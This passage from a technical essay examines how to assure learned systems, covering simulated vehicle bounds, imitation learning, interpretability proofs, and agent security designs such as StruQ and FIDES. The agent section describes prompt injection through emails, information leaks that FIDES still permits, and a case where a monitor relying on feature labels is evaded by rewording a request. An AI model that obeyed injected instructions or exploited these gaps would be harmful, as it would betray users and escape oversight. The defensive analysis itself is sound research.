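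After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound for the whole car was 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the bound after eight hours was 91.55%, which the combined method had exceeded within 15 minutes.

Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a monolith. In their printed argument, however, they simulated the whole car but checked only whether the distance estimate stayed within 0.1 m of the truth. The rest of the argument was the same as in the combined method. A direct test would have counted how often the car came within 5 m of the one in front, which is probably much rarer than an error of more than 0.1 m. If the car had kept its distance in all 3,594 of those runs, that alone would have given a bound of 99.8%.

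The run counts also cast doubt on the size of the improvement. In the combined method, perception broke its contract in 197 of 3,643 simulated runs, and another 1,876 runs counted as passes because of the guarantees, so the failure rate was 3.6% over all 5,519 runs. If the guarantees were true in the simulator, the test without them should have had the same failure rate, or about 128 failures in its 3,594 runs. It had 220, far too many to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors sometimes broke their guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other way. With 128 failures, the bound without the guarantees would have been a little over 94%, and the combined method would have gained only about a quarter of a percentage point.

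The second example is a fairer comparison. A drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 m from both the wall and the floor. It must also move closer whenever it is far enough away. This time Vin and colleagues tested the whole system's contract directly, and the drone met it in all 1,752 simulated flights. This gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability that the drone meets the contract, with 99.9% confidence.

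In the combined method, proofs and assumed guarantees covered 53% of the scenes. The same eight hours of simulation then counted as 3,718 successful flights instead of 1,752, and the bound rose to 99.81%. The largest failure rate consistent with the evidence fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

The handwritten proofs for the car took significant time, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, although the two examples were about equally complex.

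Both bounds depend on several assumptions:

- The sensors meet their makers' guarantees. For the car, Vin and colleagues also assume that the speedometer is exact and that full braking slows the car as specified at least 99% of the time. For the drone, they assume limits on how far its movements differ from its commands.
- The different pieces of evidence are independent, so that their confidence levels multiply. For the car, 99.9% for perception and 99.9% for the brakes give 99.8%.
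- The simulator behaves like the real world, and its scenes are as common as they would be in real use.

The car's contract also assumes that neither car goes faster than 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h.

In both examples, each sensor was a short program that took the true distance or position from the simulator and added an error. No neural network ran in either one. The car's "camera" added a small random error to the true distance and never processed an image. It therefore had none of the faults that make a real network hard to assure, such as failing on a particular kind of pedestrian. Vin and colleagues showed how to combine evidence about a learned component with proofs about the rest of the system, but did not produce any such evidence.

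### What testing the network still has to establish

These methods prove that the rest of the system works if perception meets a stated requirement, or calculate how often it fails if perception has stated error rates. The proofs do not depend on the network's size or design. As Zheng and colleagues point out, engineers can replace the network and keep the proofs about everything else, provided they show that the new network meets the same requirement.

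For the braking car, engineers still need evidence that the estimated distance is 28 m or less whenever the obstacle is 27 m away or less. If a regulator will accept one approach in 10,000 that breaks this rule, engineers need about 30,000 test approaches without a breach to show with 95% confidence that the car meets that limit. Another instrument has to measure the true distance in each approach. The tests must use whole approaches rather than separate images because errors can persist from one image to the next. The obstacles also have to be as varied as those on real roads.

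Engineers can use the proof to identify which errors matter, so they can ignore a bad estimate at 200 m. But the proof cannot reduce the 30,000, because it contains no information about how often the network makes a dangerous error.

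## When components change each other's inputs or are retrained

The 30,000 test approaches show how often the perception network makes a dangerous error on approaches like the recorded ones. In use, however, the car's own steering affects what its camera sees. For example, engineers might test a lane-finding network on recordings of human drivers, who keep near the middle of the lane. The car steers by the network's estimates, so a bad estimate can take it to the edge of the lane, where the markings look different and few recordings exist. The network may make errors far more often there than it did in the test.

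Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use. Darkness can cause it, as TaxiNet's error rates showed, but here the system itself causes it. A statistical guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs on which it was established, so this shift is a problem for premise 4, which requires each component to meet its specification in the conditions the whole system creates.

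### One mistake leads to the next

The effect is easiest to calculate for imitation learning, in which a network learns a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each state) by copying an expert from recordings. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a policy influences its own future inputs and proved a bound on its losses that grows with the square of the task's length.

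Suppose a policy makes T steering decisions in a row. In states like those the expert visited, it errs with probability e at each step, and each error adds 1 to the loss. If the car recovers from each mistake before the next decision, it stays in familiar states and the expected loss is eT, which is 1 when e = 0.01 and T = 100.

Now suppose the car never recovers, so that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the calculation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), which is at most e, and it costs T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore at most

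e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

or 50.5 in the example. (The exact figure is about 37, because a car that is already lost cannot make its first mistake again.) When e is small, doubling the length of the drive doubles the loss of a car that recovers and roughly quadruples the loss of one that doesn't.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is eT², about twice as large, because it assumes only that the error rate averages e over the expert's drive, so all the errors could fall on one step. For example, a policy could always get the first of 100 steps wrong but handle each of the other 99 correctly when the expert has driven up to that point. It would be 99% accurate on the recordings, but could get all 100 steps wrong when driving on its own.

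The earlier proof by induction that the camera and the steering keep the car in its lane works only if their guarantees always hold. If each camera reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof covers the drive only up to the first wrong reading.

### Training in the states the system reaches

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's drives. Then they let the policy drive, and the expert marks the right action for every state the policy reaches. The engineers add these examples to the training data, train a new policy and repeat.

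If a policy errs with probability e in the states that it reaches itself, its extra loss compared with the expert is at most

u × T × e,

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A human driver might bring the car back to the middle of the lane within three steps. Then u is about 3, and so is the bound for e = 0.01 and T = 100. If the mistake takes the car over a cliff, the expert can't help, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

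Each new policy drives a little differently and reaches different states, so the data are always slightly out of date. But Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies does almost as well on its own drives as the best single policy could do on all the collected data. Engineers still have to find that policy by testing each one on its own drives. They also need somewhere to let an imperfect policy make mistakes, such as a simulator or the two video games that Ross and colleagues used.

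### Words and steering angles

The quadratic bound takes e as given, but e may depend on the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) recount a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that longer tasks may do no extra harm if the policy learns by raising the probability it gives to the expert's actions. Language models learn to predict text this way. One reason the extra length may do no harm is that a longer recording contains more decisions to learn from, so the same number of recordings can produce a smaller e. If the policy copies the expert exactly through 95% of whole runs, it can lose at most 5% of the maximum on average, however long the runs are.

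This works for choices from a list, such as the next word or a chess move, because a policy can match them exactly. With a steering angle, the policy is always slightly wrong, and the outcome depends on whether the small errors grow. An error of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 10% at every step reaches 1.4 m after 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance would die away on their own. In their proof, the learner must control one of two possible machines, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which. Each machine's expert makes corrections that keep that machine steady but would unsettle the other. A policy that copies the expert closely therefore makes one of the machines unstable, while a policy that did nothing would be safe with both but wouldn't resemble the expert. When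 they simulated a system of this kind, sending random commands or none at all eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

The theorem covers policies that are smooth and deterministic, or that add only simple noise. More complicated policies can do better, and in the simulations, planning several actions at a time and carrying them out without new observations in between helped. Training on sufficiently varied recordings also avoids the problem. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method can reliably learn from recordings alone.

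The result also depends on the learner not knowing how the machine responds to commands. A learner that knows this can use procedures that avoid the exponential growth, though they may take too long to compute. This exception favours composition, because engineers who understand the rest of the system have the information that the learner in the proof lacks.

### Improvements that make the system worse

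Premise 4 also has to hold after further learning. Suppose perception always reports distances as 3 m too short, and a controller is trained on those reports. The car has to start braking when the obstacle is 27 m away, so the controller learns to brake at a reported 24 m. Engineers then correct the perception error. The controller still brakes at a reported 24 m, which is now the true distance, and the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s or more.

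In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe this kind of failure from their experience at Google and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a second model learns to correct the first model's output, and a third learns to correct the second's, improving any one can harm the system, so nobody dares to change them. Components can also affect each other's training data without exchanging any messages. For example, if one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes what people click on, and the second learns from those clicks. One remedy Sculley and colleagues discuss is to give each user of a model a frozen version until someone has checked the new one, but frozen versions go out of date.

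Retraining the second component doesn't always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a system in which one network estimates distances from a pair of camera images and others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They improved the first network, reducing its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors on its output. One car detector's score nevertheless fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and a second type of car detector also lost about a point. Random variation in training could explain part of these small drops, but the score of one of the two pedestrian detectors fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

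The new network was more accurate up close and less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test included only pedestrians within 20 m, for whom the new estimates were better, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the better distance estimates raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2.

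Checking changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studies a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself in use. In one case it adopted seven changes at once, each safe by itself. It had previously been better at recognising fakes than real images, but afterwards it recognised 94% of the real images and only 72% of the fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not correct the imbalance.

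### What engineers have to check again

Contracts are supposed to make such changes safe. Suppose perception's contract allows an error of up to 3 m in either direction. The old network always reported 3 m too little, which the contract allowed, and the corrected network meets the contract easily. To be safe with every report the contract permits, a controller has to brake at 27 + 3 = 30 m, and it would then be safe with both networks. The learned controller was safe only with the old network because it had adapted to the constant 3 m error, which the contract did not guarantee. Engineers could have discovered this by checking the controller against every permitted report before anyone changed the perception network.

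Once engineers have checked every component in this way, they can retrain one and verify only that one again, but its contract has to cover what the neighbouring components need. Wu and colleagues' new network had a lower average error than the old one, but it would not have refined a contract that limited the error separately at each distance. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning contracts along with the models, because the conditions in which a component is reliable change with its training data.

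With a statistical contract, engineers may have to recheck a component that nobody changed. Suppose a lane-finding network errs on 1% of the views from the middle of the lane and 20% of those from the edge. With a controller that lets the car spend 1% of its time at the edge, the network errs on

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

of the views. If a new controller cuts corners and spends 10% of the time there, the rate rises to 2.9%, although the network is the same.

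An engineer who knew only the 1.19% would have to test the network again, while one who knew both rates would only have to find out how much time the new controller spends at the edge. A probabilistic denotation is useful here because it doesn't specify how often the inputs occur. But if the new controller also drives faster and blurs the images, both rates may change.

### Guarantees at the joins

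Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Several groups have split a task into subtasks and trained a separate policy for each, so that they can calculate the whole system's chance of success. The calculation is difficult because each policy starts wherever the previous one stopped.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), Neary, Samyal and colleagues give each policy a set of entry states and a set of exit states. One policy may follow another only if its entry states include all of the other's exit states. Suppose each policy has a minimum probability of reaching an exit state within its time limit, whichever entry state it starts from. The product of these minimums along a route is then a lower bound on the probability of completing the route.

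Their test was a labyrinth that an agent had to cross with probability at least 0.95. The shortest route led through rooms with lava. The policy for one of these rooms needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88, because 10% of the agent's actions went wrong at random. The algorithm therefore switched to a longer route with five subtasks and required 0.99 for each, which is enough because 0.99⁵ is 0.951. Training took under two million steps, compared with about thirty million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because they had told their system where each subtask begins and ends. The policies could also be reused. In one case, before the agent had taken a step in a new labyrinth, the algorithm correctly predicted that existing policies would meet the requirement.

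The theorem requires a minimum success rate from every entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated each rate from 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states, which gives an average. A policy that always fails from one of its 20 entry states and always succeeds from the others would still succeed in about 95% of such runs. If the policy before it always stops in that one state, the pair never succeeds. The predictions closely matched the measured success rates in their labyrinth, so nothing this extreme happened there, but the tests do not rule it out elsewhere.

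Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, prove the minimum instead of estimating it. Along with each policy they train a second network that assigns every state a danger score, which is never negative. A verifier then checks three conditions:

1. The score is at most 1 in every entry state.
2. It is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
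3. At every step before the policy reaches its target, the score falls on average by at least some fixed amount, unless it is already above λ.

A score that tends to fall in this way is a kind of supermartingale. Since it starts at 1 or less and falls on average, it can climb to λ in at most 1/λ of the runs. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins. The score also can't keep falling forever, so the policy eventually reaches its target in all the other runs. With λ = 100, it succeeds with probability at least 99%. Žikelić and colleagues tightened this bound by using the fact that one step can raise the score only a little, which improves the 99% to 99.87% in one of their examples.

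Researchers tested the method on an agent that moves through nine rooms while random disturbances push it about. A single policy for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and they could not prove any guarantee for it. When they split the task, they found a route made of three policies, each with a proof. Each proof covers every state in a small square in the middle of the room where the policy takes over, so it holds wherever in that square the previous policy tends to arrive.

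The proved probabilities are low. The bound is 75.1% for moving from the first room to the second and 71.4% for moving from the second to the third, which multiply to 53.6% for both moves. A single policy for both moves had a bound of 57.7%, so splitting the task gave a slightly weaker result where a direct proof was possible. None of the runs the researchers plotted hit a wall, which suggests the policies are better than the bounds. The proofs also require a formula for how the agent moves and the exact distribution of the disturbances, which nobody has for a car in traffic. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses the related problem of monitoring such proofs while a system is running.

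*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) estimates where the agent enters each room. The researchers trained four policies, one for each direction of travel, and reused them in other layouts with similar rooms. They ran the policies at random to collect entry states and fitted a network to their distribution. This avoids the need for a proof that covers every possible entry state, including those that rarely occur. The guarantee for the whole route then depends on how well the estimated distribution matches the agent's actual entry states under the final plan.

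Proofs that cover every entry state are the most useful when someone retrains a policy. If engineers retrain the policy for one room, they need a new proof for that room only. Under the new policy, the agent may arrive in a different corner of the next square, but the proof for the next policy already covers that corner. The method for finding danger scores, from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), can also check an existing policy or fine-tune one that doesn't yet meet its specification.

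## Whether language models and agents can be given components with meaning

Training adjusts all of a language model's parameters together, without anyone choosing its components. According to premise 6, a system made this way cannot offer the assurance that well-understood components would. Researchers could refute the premise by finding components with a clear meaning inside a trained network, or by training a network to have them. Engineers could also leave the network as it is and surround it with components they understand.

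### When a network implements an algorithm

A network's layers compose, but each layer denotes a function on long lists of numbers. To understand the network, people need a shorter description that is true of it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when such a description is true.

In the main example, the input is four shapes in two pairs, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs. A network could get all 81 right without using this algorithm, for instance by memorising the answers.

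To claim that the network uses the algorithm, one must first provide an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each intermediate result. For example, it might assign four neurons to the first pair and four others to the second, and translate each group's activity into "match" or "no match". The alignment is correct if changing a group's activity has the same effect on the network as changing the corresponding result has on the algorithm.

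Researchers test this by copying neuron activity from one run into another. They run the network on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Then they run it on (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) and record the four neurons for the first pair, which doesn't match. Finally, they repeat the first run but overwrite those four neurons with the recorded values. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network's answer should change to "true".

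Write τ for the translation from the network's state to the algorithm's, and let each permitted change i to the network correspond to a change ω(i) to the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every such i,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

As with Scott and Strachey's numerals, translating before or after the step must give the same result. Geiger and colleagues built by hand a network that meets this condition. Their program checked every swap, including more than half a million that overwrite both groups of neurons. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that give the predicted result.

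The algorithm is not visible in the weights of a network that has learned this task from examples. Researchers found it by having a computer learn how to rotate the network's activity into a new coordinate system. The rotation serves as a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on this translation, every network implements every algorithm, under reasonable assumptions. Zadrozny's trick works the same way, except that it hides the answers in a table instead of in the translation. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. If the hypothesis is wrong, these studies may miss an algorithm that is there, and nobody has a principled rule for how far beyond linear translations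 to go.

### Short proofs about a very small model

Swapping activity is a form of testing, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a network to prove something about its performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

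There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. But each further number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models, the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 whenever a number goes up by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The model then copies that number to its output.

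This understanding divides the network into one path that sets the attention, one that copies, and one that leads straight from the last number to the output. Gross and colleagues proved that such a model is right on a sequence whenever it is right on certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers in each. For still shorter proofs they also avoided checking every combination of three numbers:

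| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three paths, simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Fewer combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Fewer combinations, paths bounded more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two rows differ because the problem interval arithmetic had with x − x also arises when two paths depend on the same number. For the third row, the researchers moved the shared part into a single term before taking the bounds. Some cruder proofs gave a bound of almost zero. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

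Several matrices together determine the attention. When Gross and colleagues replaced each one with a simpler version, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their models had only one layer, far fewer than large language models have.

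Later proofs cover networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and more general operations of this kind. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is that people have to write them by hand. AI that writes proofs may remove that obstacle, but it would still need a reason why the errors don't accumulate.

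### Training a network to have readable components

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training to make components easier to find. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, which left the circuit for that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

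One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. A person can understand these components even though nobody designed them.

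Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model takes a signal that marks opening brackets and averages it over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so they expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Both this model and dense models of similar ability made that mistake, which tests on short lists alone would not have revealed.

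The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to work out. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. This is good evidence about 20 tasks, but not a proof. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have individual explanations, far more than in dense models.

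Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They suggest instead making readable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, or making a sparse model that stands in for a large one on a single important matter, such as deception. They warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, premise 1 fails for those models, whatever method researchers use to interpret them.

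### Proofs about circuits

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used the network verifier α,β-CROWN. They put the circuit and the full network side by side, gave both the same input, and had the verifier prove that their outputs stay close for every small change to a given set of pictures. Every circuit found this way has the property by construction. Circuits that had passed a check on samples often lacked it:

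| Pictures | Sampled circuits with the property | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Taxiways | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes are numbers of neurons for the digits and numbers of filters for the rest. A filter is a group of neurons that detects one pattern. The proved circuits are hardly larger than the sampled ones, so the guarantee mostly requires more computing time, since sampling took less than a second. But these were small image classifiers, and the proof establishes only that the circuit imitates the network near those pictures, so people still have to work out what the circuit does.

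More than one circuit may also explain the same behavior. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines six units by "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output always equals its second input, x₂. The first unit alone computes x₂. The second and fourth units compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which also combine to give x₂. These two circuits share no units, neither works if a unit is removed, and both match the network's output exactly. An engineer who finds one of them can describe the output correctly, but has found only one of at least two accounts of how the network computes it.

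Researchers often study larger language models through a second network that imitates part of the model using features with readable labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Depending on the model, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same on average, and only about 5 to 14 did when another model rephrased the whole sentence. In one case, features about workplace culture replaced features about growing a pathogen, so a monitor that relied on the labels would have blocked the first wording and allowed the second. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the model, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements.

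They also used a verifier to bound how much the stand-ins could differ from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, over whole ranges of synonyms. The difference was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proved bound by about 90%, but even then they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would stay active.

Ladner and Althoff have so far verified each layer of GPT-2 separately. To cover the whole model, they propose a chain of contracts, in which the outputs proved possible for one block must lie within the inputs assumed for the next. This condition isn't yet met, and at one layer the assumed range was five times too small. The version of GPT-2 they used has about 124 million parameters, and the largest models have thousands of times as many. The accuracy proofs by Gross and colleagues cover whole networks, but ones with fewer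 than 10,000 parameters.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Developers build agents by connecting a language model to tools, a memory and often other models. These components have names and interfaces. An email tool, for instance, takes a recipient and a message, but the message is in ordinary language, which has no agreed formal semantics. If one component sends another the instruction "deal with the urgent ones first", an engineer cannot derive which emails the second will answer.

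Language models also receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single text. If an assistant reads an email containing the sentence "forward the latest message to this address", it may obey, which security researchers call prompt injection. *StruQ* (2024) compares this to an older problem in databases, where attackers could slip commands into data until programmers began to pass the two separately. It proposes giving language models one input for instructions and another for data, and training them to follow only the instructions in the first. Because the model learns this separation in training, whereas a database enforces it in code, engineers have to measure how often it works.

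*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. FIDES labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text derived from both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Because nobody can tell which parts of the input a language model used, FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the input. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels. It can, for example, refuse to send a message unless the decision to send came from trusted data and every recipient may read the contents.

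With these rules alone, an assistant could no longer send anything after reading a single email from outside. FIDES therefore stores such an email in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. If the user wants a summary sent to a colleague, the main model calls a second, isolated language model with no tools to summarise the email. The summary goes into another variable, which the main model sends without reading its contents. The user's request alone determines the action and the recipient, so nothing in the email can change them.

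The email can still change the summary. If the email contains an instruction to report that the project is cancelled, the isolated model may write that, and the colleague will then receive a false message from the right sender through a permitted channel.

FIDES with suitable policies stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the stronger o1. These models are now old, but the same guarantee holds for newer ones because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

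The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Suppose the agent opens a company's public website only if a secret email mentions a merger. Anyone who knows this and sees the visit learns that the email mentions one, even though no secret text has left the system. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because the agent could then use almost no public tools after reading something secret.

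FIDES can also let untrusted data influence a decision through a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of information. But combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many answers were used. Twenty answers could carry 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million actions. A designer who allows many such answers would need to limit the total information they carry, just as the hospital limits total privacy loss.

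This kind of guarantee composes because the rules for combining labels use only the labels. An engineer can connect two agents without knowing what they will write to each other, as long as every message carries its label and a program checks every tool call. *Flowsh* (2026) uses such labels in a command shell for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also applies them to an agent's memory, which could otherwise leak information between sessions.

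### Contracts for agents

Other designs use contracts to specify what an agent does with its tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines an agent's trace as its sequence of tool calls. The contract for an agent that handles refunds might assume that another service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount. A monitor can detect a violation of this guarantee from a single call. The contract may also require the agent to respond eventually to every request, but while the run continues, the monitor can report only that a response is still due.

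Agents often delegate work to other agents. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) treats delegation as a quotient, the operation that gave the loosest acceptable contract for the car's missing component. The delegate's contract then contains whatever the rest of the system doesn't already guarantee. In the sepsis teams, where often nobody tested the assembled program, this calculation would probably have put the detection requirement in somebody's contract.

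*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that software contracts don't transfer directly to agents, because an agent's instructions are prose and its behaviour varies from run to run. It uses contracts that an agent satisfies with a stated probability, and combines them without assuming that failures are independent. Someone still has to establish the probability for each agent. Zheng and colleagues stress that a contract for a learned component only documents what the component should do, and recommend that the component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

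These contracts all concern things a program can check, such as amounts, recipients and the order of calls. The refund agent could stay within every limit and still refund a customer who had lied. Even a checkable record may be incomplete. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent records a payment as within budget, although the service may have charged extra fees.

A program can also check some content, such as code that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Summaries, diagnoses and advice usually have no such specification. "Each agent summarises faithfully" can't serve as a contract without a precise meaning for "faithfully", because no one could derive from it how accurate a summary of ten summaries will be.

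### Two readings of premise 6

A defender of the premise can point out that each guarantee here comes from something people understand. Gross and colleagues needed to know how their model used attention, and the proof about FIDES concerns labels and a short checking program and does not rely on the language model. The guarantees extend only as far as this understanding, and they fall well short of showing that the agent's answer is true. On this reading, the research supports Russell, because builders obtained assurance only where they had components with meaning.

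A critic can reply that some systems trained end to end, which the premise is about, now come with proofs. For example, the transformers that pick the largest number learned their weights through ordinary training. FIDES can also control where data goes while using a model that nobody understands. The critic can also ask what "the same" assurance would be. Nobody has built an AI from well-understood components that summarises arbitrary emails with guaranteed accuracy. A hand-written summariser would face the same difficulty, because there is no specification of a good summary.

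The critic is right about permissions and data flow. When engineers put a verified check around the model, they can make high-confidence statements about these properties, so Russell's stronger claim, that such statements are impossible for current technology, is false here. His weaker claim, that black-box AI is unlikely to support the assurance society needs, remains plausible for what the model writes. How much this matters depends on the model's job. If an email assistant can message only three colleagues, a bad summary does limited harm and someone can correct it. But when a model advises doctors on doses, wrong advice can kill a patient, and restricting where the model may send it offers little protection.

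## From a proof about components to assurance about a machine in the world

Premise 5 is that the specifications are true of the machine in the world. Every derivation about the braking car used a number called the distance, which the controller compares with a threshold of 28. The proofs are about that number, but a crash depends on the actual gap between the bumper and the obstacle. Some statement has to connect the two, and a proof about the controller can't supply it.

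### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out which statements the connection needs. A requirement describes how people want the world to be. A specification describes what the machine does at the point where it meets the world. Domain knowledge describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The work on requirements is complete when

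domain knowledge and specification together imply the requirement.

Zave sums up the framework by writing that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. This can't serve as a specification, because the turnstile's computer receives no signal when someone enters, and it can't make anyone pay. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Every entry follows a separate push, so entries never exceed pushes, and nobody can push a locked barrier. It is therefore enough for the computer to keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes. (It also has to lock the barrier before the next visitor can push,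 which depends on how long the barrier takes to turn.)

Each basic term in these statements needs a designation, an informal description that lets people recognise what the term refers to in the world. Jackson and Zave designate an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier all the way and so gets into the zoo. A boy who climbs over the barrier therefore doesn't count as an entry, and the formal requirement stays true however many boys climb over, even though the zoo loses money. Nobody could find this mistake by checking the formulas, because it is in the English sentence that connects a formal term to the turnstile.

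For the car, the requirement is to stop before the obstacle, and the controller's specification is to brake fully when the estimated distance is 28 m or less. The engineer who writes the controller treats the contracts for perception and the brakes as domain knowledge. The perception contract and a designation of "distance" together link the controller's variable to the road. Under that contract, each estimate is within 1 m of the true distance.

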